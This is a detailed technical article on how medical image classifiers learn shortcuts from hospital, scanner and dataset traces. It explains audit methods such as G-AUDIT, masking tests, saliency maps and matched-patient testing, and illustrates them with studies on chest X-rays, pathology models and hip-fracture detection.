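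A linear classifier trained with source labels on the same DINOv2 embeddings scored 66.9%. Not all of that accuracy comes from content, because the embeddings still contain traces of image size. When the team enlarged DataComp images with software that adds plausible detail, a linear classifier on the embeddings distinguished the enlarged versions from the originals with 76.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Clustering scored exactly at chance on this task, as expected if it is unaffected by such traces.

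So the 47% probably underestimates the differences in content, and the 84.7% certainly overestimates them. The captions suggest a figure of around 65%. Liu and He's study also provides some evidence that networks learn content. They froze a network trained only to tell the three collections apart, then trained a linear classifier on top of it to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. It scored 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. That would be surprising if the network had learned only to detect resizing.

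The dispute matters less for a disease detector. If one hospital exports smaller files and also has more sick patients, the resizing trace predicts the disease just as a difference in content would.

### Chest X-rays and brain scans

Collections of chest X-rays are easier to tell apart than collections of web photographs. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) used four popular public collections: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC, all from the United States, and PadChest. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each, converted them to the same format and size, and kept each patient's images together.

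They also tried to remove the obvious clues by cropping every X-ray to the lungs and covering the top two corners, where markers and text usually appear, with black squares. Their best network, a standard design called ResNet-50, still identified the collection almost perfectly. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a collection's images that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that collection. Guessing would score about 25.

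| What ResNet-50 received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| X-ray cropped to the lungs | 99.3 |
| Lungs, heart and main vessels only | 99.0 |
| Cropped X-ray, cut into squares and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Cropped X-ray, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7 |
| Outlines of organs and bones | 88.6 |
| Filled-in shapes of organs and bones | 86.6 |
| Cropped X-ray, all pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

Randomly changing brightness, sharpness and texture during training did little to hide where the X-rays came from. With 13 such changes, the score on the cropped X-rays was still 98.3. When Dack and Dai added a technique that blends pairs of images, the score fell only to 96.0.

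They conclude that brightness and texture drive the result and that anatomy is largely irrelevant. The claim about brightness and texture is well supported, since the score stayed far above guessing even after all the pixels were shuffled, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mixture of grey levels. But the claim about anatomy is too strong, because outlines alone gave a score of 88.6. The left lung filled 16.8% of the picture on average in PadChest and 12.2% in CheXpert. Differences like this could come from the patients' build, how they stood or lay, or how tightly the technicians framed the image. Another network drew the outlines, and it may draw them slightly differently on different hospitals' images.

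Saleknia and Sabokrou's objection also applies here, because the PadChest images were originally smaller than the others. But it is unlikely to explain everything, because the score was still 93.7 when the X-rays were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which should remove most of the fine patterns that resizing leaves. Broad differences in contrast survive shrinking and seem a more likely cue.

As Saleknia and Sabokrou describe, Wachinger and colleagues identified which dataset a brain MRI scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. Wachinger's team also found that harmonisation, which adjusts scans to make sites more alike, reduced the bias. In another study, the team applied the test to 15 large public collections of brain scans.

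### Hospital signatures in pathology models

In pathology, most of the recent studies test foundation models, the large pretrained networks that other developers build on. These studies use the same method as Liu and He's experiment with frozen embeddings. Researchers feed small patches of a tissue slide to the model without changing its weights, then train a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the embeddings.

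*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that training on millions of images had not made these models insensitive to the laboratory a slide came from. The embeddings still contained hospital signatures, which dominated the distances between embeddings, so two patches could be close together because they came from the same hospital rather than because they showed the same tissue. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of the slides to a common standard, did not remove the signatures.

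*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) made a larger comparison, covering ten public models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of them. The ten-model study also introduced a robustness index, which compares how strongly the embeddings reflect biology with how strongly they reflect the hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that its embeddings reflected biology more strongly than the hospital.

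The 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested gave similar results. BIFOLD reports that a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. The team had balanced the tissue types across hospitals, so the classifier could not recognise a hospital by the cancers it treated. Some models' embeddings reflected the hospital more strongly than others. In one test on breast-cancer patients' tissue, the embeddings of a model called Phikon-v2 grouped first by hospital. Those of Virchow2 grouped first by whether the tissue was normal or cancerous, and by hospital only within those groups. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69).

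Even with balanced samples, a classifier may be detecting differences between patients, because the same cancer can look different in different groups. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) addressed this problem after its models performed worse on slides from a new hospital. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish patches from that hospital from patches in the public collection that had supplied the training data. It reached an AUC of 1.00, even on patches that showed only fat, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The difference therefore almost certainly lies in how the laboratories prepared or scanned the slides. Other researchers could run the same check on a blank corner of an X-ray or the healthy skin around a mole, though skin also differs between patients.

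### What a score means

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the classifier may be too poor to find the trace. On Dack and Dai's organ outlines, ResNet-50 scored 88.6, while a vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored only 61.3. Testing only the transformer would have made the outlines seem much less revealing than they are.

A trace can also be too rare to raise average accuracy much. Suppose 5% of one hospital's X-rays carry a distinctive marker and the images are otherwise identical to another hospital's. The best possible classifier would be right 52.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in a test with 1,000 images. A disease detector could still go wrong on every patient whose X-ray has the marker. Zeng and colleagues also point out that the test only compares collections, so it cannot detect a bias within a single one. To find such a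 bias, researchers need a way to divide the collection, such as by scanner.

A high score shows that a trace exists and that a network can learn it, but not that a disease detector uses it. In Drenkow's terms, source classification measures detectability but not utility. In the pneumonia experiment with equal prevalence, for example, the hospital was easy to detect but useless for predicting the disease.

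A stronger trace of the hospital does not always do more damage. Carretero and colleagues also measured how strongly their six pathology models encoded the hospital, and compared this with each model's diagnostic accuracy, averaged over all levels of association between hospital and diagnosis. Across the four tasks, models with a weaker hospital signal tended to be more accurate. CONCH and KEEP, with the weakest signals, had the highest averages, and KAIKO, with the strongest, had the lowest. But on slides of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients, with one of the two methods for combining patches, KEEP scored 54.8%, the worst of the six and little better than guessing, while KAIKO scored 61.6%. KEEP may just be bad at that task, since the average also depends on how well a model recognises the disease.

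## Searching a dataset for misleading cues

Source classification can show that images carry a trace of their origin, but the trace matters only if it also correlates with the diagnosis. If a dataset records attributes such as the scanner or the year, researchers can measure how well the images reveal each attribute and how strongly it correlates with the diagnosis. To find unrecorded cues, they can mask the parts of the images that show the disease and check whether a network can still predict the diagnosis.

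### How much an attribute reveals about the diagnosis

G-AUDIT, a procedure developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, checks recorded attributes by rating each one on utility and detectability. It doesn't require training a disease detector first. Drenkow and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2025, and npj Digital Medicine published it in 2026.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

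MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no diagnosis with prevalence q, it equals −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This is 1 bit when half the patients have the disease and 0 when they all have the same diagnosis. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

In the two-clinic collection, 22% of the photographs show cancer, so H(Y) is 0.76 bits. The entropy is 0.97 bits within clinic A, where 40% show cancer, and 0.24 bits within clinic B, where 4% do. The average is 0.61 bits, so knowing the clinic removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty, a fifth of the original.

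Unlike correlation, mutual information works for attributes with no natural order, such as the name of a hospital. But an attribute with many values can look informative by chance. A patient number would seem to predict every diagnosis perfectly, because no two patients share one. G-AUDIT therefore rescales the result and subtracts the amount expected by chance. On a rescaled measure of this kind, the clinic in the example would score between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the formula.

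### Predicting the attribute from the image

To measure detectability, the team trains a network to predict the attribute from the image. They use cross-validation so that the audit covers the whole collection without testing a network on images it was trained on. They divide the images into several parts, train a network on all but one, and predict the attribute for the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction Â for every image. Detectability is the mutual information between Â and the true attribute.

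A high score can be misleading if the attribute is correlated with the disease. Suppose both skin clinics had used the same camera, so that the photographs contained no trace of the clinic. A network that recognised cancer perfectly could still guess clinic A for every cancer and clinic B for every other photograph. It would be right for 680 of the 1,000 photographs despite detecting only the cancer.

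Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with an artifact that did not exist. They left a set of skin images unchanged and invented an attribute that agreed with malignancy more often than chance. When the agreement was strong enough, networks predicted the invented attribute well above chance. The remedy was to measure the shared information among images with the same diagnosis:

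CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

By this measure, the predictions contained no detectable information about the invented attribute.

Correcting for the diagnosis reduced sensitivity only slightly. Pavlak and colleagues also added real noise to some images at decreasing strengths. Networks detected the stronger noise perfectly. When the noise was a fifth as strong as the weakest they could detect perfectly, their AUC fell to 0.71, and the corrected measure still picked it up. After a further tenfold reduction, both measures were near chance.

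G-AUDIT instead trains a separate network for each diagnosis. This may not be enough if the team then pools the predictions and calculates ordinary mutual information, as the paper describes. Even if the photographs held no trace of the clinic, a network trained only on cancers could always predict "clinic A", and one trained only on harmless lesions could always predict "clinic B". Their pooled predictions would again be right 68% of the time. Calculating the mutual information within each diagnosis, as in *Data AUDIT*, avoids this.

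Whether to correct for the label depends on what causes what. A tumour changes how a photograph looks, so a network can use the tumour to guess the attribute, and the correction is needed. In intensive care data, the measurements describe conditions that may lead to the label, death. Suppose injuries and a certain disease are unrelated, but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so the two appear linked. Correcting for death would create this false association, and Drenkow and colleagues advise against it in such cases.

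### The audit of 25,331 skin images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, leaving out any with missing attributes. They grouped the diagnoses as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
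| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Height and width are the original image dimensions in pixels, and the networks could infer them even though the team had resized and cropped every image to the same format. The resizing may have left traces, as Saleknia and Sabokrou found with web photographs, or each camera's images may have a recognisable look.

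Year, height and width are probably all proxies for the clinic or the camera, so they are better seen as one problem. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes an example from the team that closely resembles the two invented clinics, except that in its version one clinic also regularly put rulers in its photographs.

Age has nearly as much utility as the year, but the networks could hardly detect it. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no measurable utility, so using it as a shortcut would not help a network on this collection. A detector could still work less well for some skin colours. If a collection contains few patients with dark skin, a network may learn less about how their cancers look, and utility does not measure this.

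Ordinary accuracy scores would have ranked the attributes differently. The networks' F1 score, averaged over all possible values of the attribute, was 0.74 for sex and 0.51 for image width. But guessing would score about 0.5 for sex, which has two values, and much less for width, which the team had sorted into many narrow ranges. Mutual information accounts for this difference.

### Estimating the worst case

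A utility of 0.05 seems weak, and it is hard to tell whether it is worth worrying about. If half of the images carry a marker and half of the patients have the disease, a utility of 0.05 means that the marker and the disease are both present or both absent in about 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

Drenkow and colleagues translate utility into a possible loss of accuracy by using an artificial marker that a network can always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They start with a marker that matches the diagnosis in every image, then reverse it in a random share of images until it has the utility they want. They train a disease detector on these images and test it on two sets. In the first, the marker goes with the disease as it did in training. In the second, every healthy patient has the marker and no diseased patient does. The difference in AUC between the two sets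 is their estimate of the worst-case loss.

The drop was about 0.2 for the utilities of year, height and width, enough to turn a good detector into a mediocre one. A real hospital is unlikely to cause such a large drop through the marker alone, because its equipment would have to point to the wrong diagnosis for every patient. At a clinic with a single camera, the cue would be useless but not misleading.

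The team calls the estimate an approximate upper bound. It is only approximate because a network may extract a trace that covers the whole image more easily than a small watermark, and such a trace could then do more harm at the same utility.

*Data AUDIT* provides better evidence that the two scores predict harm. Pavlak and colleagues inserted several kinds of artifact into skin images and varied how strongly each was associated with cancer, giving 36 combinations. Their test detected 32. The other four involved very mild compression, which had almost no effect on the disease detectors. Among artifacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops in AUC, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. Because the artifacts were inserted artificially, the experiment does not show how well the scores predict harm from a real scanner.

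G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records that might contain stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. The team was unsure whether to correct for the label in this dataset, so they calculated detectability both ways and found little difference. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Some attributes could lower the AUC for predicting death by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

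### What the records leave out

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone recorded. When Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, an older collection of skin images from two sites, the data source ranked as the greatest concern, above skin colour, rulers and ink markings. They could rank it only because they knew which source each image came from. Image size is useful because every file contains it, even if nobody recorded the camera or the clinic.

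Testing attributes one by one can also miss combinations. Suppose a marker on the left is associated with cancer at one hospital and with health at another. If the hospitals are the same size and have mirror-image patterns, neither the marker's position nor the hospital has any utility on its own, but together they could still predict the diagnosis.

An attribute can also score high without being misleading. Older people get more skin cancer, so a detector might reasonably use signs of age. Pavlak's team left age, sex and location on the body out of its ranking for this reason. G-AUDIT identifies associations that a network could exploit, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which are legitimate.

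Newer toolkits combine many tests. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) includes more than 20, many of which need only a model's embeddings, so a hospital could check a commercial model without access to its inner workings. The toolkit counts how many tests agree, because a test that looks for one kind of pattern can miss another. On chest X-rays, for example, simple classifiers could predict a patient's sex from the embeddings but not race, while some of the other tests flagged both.

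The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the 13 tests that the team compared raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut. Only two to five of the other ten flagged sex, age or race in the chest X-rays. Within each model, every test also gave the same result for age as for race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes/no thresholds, which can hide differences between attributes. The toolkit still needs recorded attributes, so it does not solve the problem of unrecorded cues.

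### Hiding the disease

Researchers can search for unknown cues by removing the part of the image where the disease would appear. If a network still predicts the diagnosis, something else in the image must be associated with it. Bissoto and colleagues did this by covering skin lesions with black boxes.

There are two ways to run the test. Training a new network on the altered images shows whether the rest of the image contains information about the label, which is a property of the dataset. Giving the altered images to a network that was trained on whole images shows whether that network can use the information. A low score on the second test may mean that the network can't use it, or only that the network wasn't trained on images with holes.

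The shape of the blanked-out area also matters. If a program blanks out the lungs along their exact outline, the black area still shows their size and shape. A plain rectangle hides this but also covers more of the surroundings, so both are worth trying.

Sourget and colleagues covered the lungs in PadChest X-rays with a rectangle, and networks could still detect all five conditions, including pneumonia. When the team gradually enlarged the blank area in the test images, a network trained on whole X-rays kept predicting pneumonia better than chance until the images were entirely blank.

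The team also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read masked X-rays. With the lungs hidden, the resident found 2 of the 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing. So the networks were probably using something a doctor would not. However, the comparison is small, and the resident also had difficulty reading whole X-rays without knowing the angle or the patient's history.

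### Thirteen cancer collections and a problem with accuracy

A stricter version of the test keeps only a small piece of background. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) applied it to 13 widely used cancer datasets. They cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from each corner and the centre of every image. They then trained four standard networks on each set of squares and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on whole images.

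Some results seem alarming. On DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, the networks were 93.42% accurate when shown only squares from the corners of the images, compared with 94% to 95% on whole images. Okonoda and colleagues compare such figures with the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that bias is widespread.

But when most images in a collection are benign, a network can beat 50% accuracy by calling everything benign, so 50% is the wrong comparison. On DermaMNIST, all four networks had exactly the same accuracy on all four corners. Four different networks are unlikely to extract a cue equally well from four different places, so they probably all gave the more common answer every time.

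The more detailed results support this explanation:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on the small squares | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue (BreakHis, 40× magnification), VGG16 | about 72% | called almost every cancer "cancer"; about 68% of the images show cancer |
| Breast tissue (same images), DenseNet | 55% to 56% | did worse than always answering "cancer" |
| Skin images (ISIC 2018), all four networks | 61% to 64% | found only 2% to 8% of the cancers |
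| Skin images (ISIC 2019), all four networks | 41% to 64% | mostly close to guessing |

The paper describes the last two tests as balanced, with equal numbers of images in each class. That cannot be right for ISIC 2018, because a network that finds at most 8% of the cancers can be no more than 54% accurate on a balanced test set. This discrepancy also makes it hard to rely on another balanced experiment, in which the team reports accuracies above 90% for small squares of skin.

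Tissue slides pose a further problem because a small square from the corner is not just background. It can contain tumour cells or the colour of the stain around them. On BreakHis, a set of breast-tissue images, the networks were about 85% accurate or better on the squares and over 89% on whole images. The tissue itself may explain much of the accuracy on the squares. BreakHis also has 7,909 images from only 82 patients, and the paper mentions a standard random split but no effort to keep each patient's images together. A network could therefore learn to recognise patients by their stain.

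The study does not show that the 13 collections are free of bias. ISIC 2019 did well in this test, but G-AUDIT found that its year and image size were detectable and associated with cancer. A cue with a utility of 0.05 might raise accuracy only to around 60%, even if the network could detect it perfectly. A tiny square may also contain only part of the trace. Reporting the AUC would have made the results much easier to interpret, because a network that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 0.5 however common the disease is.

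Earlier experiments with small squares are more convincing because the accuracy was much further above chance. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a collection of portraits in which a network identified the person from a blank corner of the background. It was right about 88% of the time, compared with less than 4% for guessing. On Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract, accuracy was about 31%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

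Many medical images have no blank background to cut out. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the whole image, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This removes fine noise but keeps large shapes. The transforms should affect the visible content and the hidden trace differently, so comparing a network's accuracy before and after might reveal the trace. But some diseases show up as fine texture, which the filter would also remove.

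### A shortcut inside the disease region

The removal test can miss a shortcut that is in the same place as the disease. Sourget and colleagues found such a case in Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three cameras. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the hollow at its centre, called the cup. A large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

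| What the network saw in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the optic disc, cut out along its edge | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc blanked out along its edge | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc blanked out | 0.44 |

The networks did best when the disc was visible and did little better than guessing, or worse, when it was not. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the cameras and the background were not a problem.

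The team then slightly enlarged the cut-outs in the test images for only one of the two groups, healthy eyes or eyes with glaucoma. This should not have made the disease any easier to recognise, but the AUC of the networks that saw only the disc rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. These networks were evidently very sensitive to the size of the visible area.

This might also explain why they did better than networks that saw the whole photograph, since cutting out the disc along its edge makes its size obvious. The experiment shows that finding the right region is not enough, though it does not prove that a network trained on whole photographs uses disc size in the same way. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on this shortcut could make more mistakes for people from groups that are rare in the training data.

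### Maps of influential pixels

Researchers often use software, rather than hiding parts of the image by hand, to find which pixels influenced a network's answer. Some programs calculate how much the network's score for that answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover many small areas, one at a time or in combination, and record how the score changes. Both methods produce a map that can be laid over the image, like the ones Zech made for chest X-rays.

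These maps can be very useful when the cue is an object. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports on a study by Paul Yi and colleagues, who trained networks to find abnormalities in 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. A radiologist looked at maps for 500 test images. In 89% of them, the map highlighted the printed labels that identify the radiographer or the side of the body. A network trained on only the labels had an AUC of 0.638, so the labels contained information about the diagnosis. When the team covered the labels and trained again, the maps shifted to bones and other anatomy in 91% of cases, and the AUC rose from 0.844 to 0.857.

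A faint trace spread over the whole image is much harder to see on a map. Suppose a metal token of 20 by 20 pixels and a scanner's noise pattern each raise the score by the same amount in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The token's influence is concentrated in 400 pixels, while the noise's is spread over about 50,000. The noise therefore has about 125 times less influence per pixel and would appear as a faint haze rather than a bright spot like the token.

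Covering one area at a time can also miss cues that appear in several places. Zech's team found that many separate regions of an X-ray could each identify the hospital. If a program covers one of them, the network can still use the others, so its score hardly changes and no region seems important.

Even a clear map shows only which parts of an image the network used. In the eye photographs, maps highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would want, but the network could have been using the disc's size. A highlighted area over a lung could likewise mean that the network was responding to pneumonia or to the scanner's noise there.

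### Testing the maps on planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image datasets to test whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in each collection they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. To confirm that the networks relied on the cue, they required that adding it to images of other classes change the answer to the class trained with it more than 85% of the time. In unbiased comparison networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

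When the test images contained the tag, four kinds of map usually highlighted it, but they did much worse with the blurred background. When the test images did not contain the cue, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. This is a serious limitation for someone who does not know what to look for, because they may never examine an image that contains the cue.

The maps also seemed to highlight cues that the network had ignored. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, scoring a perfect match as 1. Maps from networks that used the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88. Maps from networks that ignored it scored about the same, 0.73 to 0.81.

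These similarity scores are hard to interpret, though. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried the same measure on simple artificial pictures with maps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 out of 1. Two maps can evidently count as similar without showing anything meaningful, so the false alarms may be less common than the scores suggest.

The experiment with people does not depend on this measure. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For the biased classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps may have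 made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier.

Only one group gave it a lower rating, with a median of 2. This group had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Someone must therefore already suspect a visible cue before TCAV can confirm it.

The maps may contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased networks for each of three planted cues, again on simple pictures. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a single map came from a biased network. On maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the picture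 did not contain the cue. However, it had been trained on networks with that same cue, which researchers do not have when searching for an unknown one.

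## Testing a model on matched patients and at other hospitals

Searching a dataset shows which cues a network could use. To find out whether a trained disease detector uses them, researchers have to test it on images in which those cues are no longer correlated with the disease. An internal test can't show this, because its images have the same correlations as the training data.

Testing the model on data from other hospitals can break these associations. So can a matched test, which compares diseased patients with healthy ones who are alike in age, scanner and other recorded variables.

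### How an internal test can favour the biased model

An internal test can even rank a biased detector above a better one. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They used photoacoustic images from two devices of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light.

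Each training set had 96 images, half from each device and half from people with the disease. In the balanced set, half of each device's images showed disease. In the biased set, three quarters of one device's images did, and one quarter of the other's. The team tested both detectors on new images from the same two devices, and varied the association between device and disease in the test images too. The AUCs come from the study's supplement.

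| Link between device and disease in the test images | Biased detector | Balanced detector |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, same direction as in the biased training set | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Same as in the biased training set | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Perfect, opposite direction | 0.34 | 0.78 |

A developer with only the biased collection would see just the second row and pick the worse detector. The test was small, so the lead of 0.82 over 0.76 could be due to chance. The difference in the last row is much too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.16 to 0.54 and 0.59 to 0.95) don't overlap.

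Counting pairs of patients, as with the pneumonia detector, shows where the 0.82 comes from. In a test set like the biased training set, the device points to the right patient in 56% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75) and to the wrong one in 6% (0.25 × 0.25). In the other 38%, both patients were on the same device. The first and last rows of the table give the AUC for the two kinds of pair that cross devices, and the third row then implies an AUC of about 0.72 within a device:

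0.56 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.34 + 0.38 × 0.72 = 0.82

The device helps in nine times as many pairs as it hurts, so using it as a shortcut raises a model's score on the internal test. Within a single device, the balanced detector scored slightly higher, at roughly 0.78.

The team also trained a detector under perfect confounding, with all the diseased patients imaged on one device. Its AUC was 1.00 when the test images had the same pattern, 0.50 when disease and device were unrelated, and 0.00 when the pattern was reversed. A rule based only on the device would have the same three AUCs.

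Buying identical machines would not have prevented this. One device had broken sensors and ring-shaped noise, and the other had sensors that responded slightly too early. After Bender and colleagues corrected these faults in the images, a network given data from all the laser's wavelengths could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0, even from a patch of 6 by 6 millimetres. Some of the difference may come from how hard staff press the probe, which changes how deep the skin appears in the image.

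### How to run a matched test

A matched test needs no new training. Researchers take the finished detector and, for each diseased image in the test set, choose the healthy image that is most similar in the recorded variables. One common measure of difference, Gower's distance, averages over K variables:

d(i, j) = (1/K) · Σₖ dₖ(i, j)

For a category such as the scanner, dₖ is 0 if the two images agree and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, dₖ is the difference divided by the variable's full range.

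If the matching works, the disease is equally common among patients imaged on each scanner in the new test set. A detector that still gives higher scores to images from one scanner is then adding noise to its scores, so its AUC falls. The AUC should stay about the same if the detector relies on signs of the disease instead.

Researchers should also draw a control set of the same size with randomly chosen healthy images, because only the difference between the control set and the matched set is due to matching. To check that the matching succeeded, they should confirm that a simple model given only the matched variables does no better than guessing. The average in the formula can hide a mismatch, since two images that agree on nearly everything else may still come from different scanners.

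### The hip-fracture study

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019, preprint 2018). They used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, taken on 12 scanners, of which only 3% showed a fracture. They trained on about three quarters of the X-rays.

They first tested what models could predict from an X-ray besides a fracture. They chose five variables about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Models predicted fracture and all 19 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for priority. The perfect score is a little less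 impressive because, for variables with many categories, the team kept only the two most common.

Fifteen of these 19 variables were also associated with fracture across the whole collection, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner. A model given only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the model given only the X-ray. Adding the X-ray to the hospital variables did not improve the predictions.

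The team then tested the X-ray model on matched patients. The test sets below contain the same 207 fracture images and differ only in their healthy images. The false-alarm rates come from the preprint. The cutoff was set separately for each test set so that the model caught 74% to 78% of the fractures.

| Healthy X-rays in the test set | Total X-rays | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5,970 | 0.78 | 26% |
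| Random selection | 416 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 | 63% |

The model's scores for the fractures were the same throughout, but once the healthy patients resembled the fracture patients in their symptoms and their route through the hospital, the model could no longer tell the two groups apart. Matching on age and sex alone, the variables that public datasets are most likely to record, would have left the problem almost completely hidden.

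Symptoms and hospital procedures are too closely correlated for the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 to show how much the model relied on symptoms, or for the drop from 0.67 to 0.52 to show how much it relied on procedures. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on symptoms, fractures also became equally common on the two most-used scanners, probably because the hospital sends patients with different symptoms to different places.

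The result is also better evidence about this particular model than about hip X-rays. The team shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on ordinary photographs. They then reduced the network's 2,048 output numbers to the ten combinations that captured the most variation between images, and trained only a simple classifier on those ten. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This process could easily lose a thin fracture line but would almost certainly preserve differences between scanners. The training set also had only 572 fractures. Badgeley and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and explain that they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one.

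### A fracture detector that passed

The same team reran the test on a hip-fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both on a random selection and after full matching, so a fracture detector does not have to depend on confounders.

Gale's model had several advantages. It trained on twice as many images, with fractures in 12% of them, and people had partly checked the labels. A first network found the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed the edges where markers often appear. A second network then examined the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Any of these could explain the difference, and the study can't separate their effects.

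The test of Gale's model was also easier. Fewer variables were available for matching, and all the patients came from emergency departments, where fracture was less strongly associated with hospital procedures. But the weak association is also a reason to trust the result, because a shortcut can be only as accurate as the association behind it, and a weak one could not produce an AUC of 0.99.

### Why the source of the prediction matters to a doctor

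A model that relies on associations at Mount Sinai will keep predicting fractures there if those associations stay the same. But it can still mislead a doctor who knows the patient. Suppose the doctor raises her estimate of the chance of a fracture because the patient is old and has just fallen, then raises it again because the model gives a high score. If the score was high for the same reasons, she has counted the same evidence twice.

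Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the X-ray model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on both reached 0.86. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Double counting can do more damage to the predicted probabilities by making them too extreme.

### What matching costs and where it misleads

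The fully matched test used 411 of the 5,970 test images, which looks like an enormous waste. It costs less precision than one might expect, because the number of fractures was the main limit all along. For a detector close to guessing, the standard error of the AUC with n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy images is about

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)]

This gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.040 for the full test set and ±0.056 for the matched one. With four matched healthy images per fracture instead of one, the margin would be ±0.044, but good matches would be harder to find. The formula assumes independent images, and the 411 images came from only 186 patients, so the true margin is probably wider. The reported interval for the fully matched AUC, 0.46 to 0.58, is consistent with a weak ability to detect fractures.

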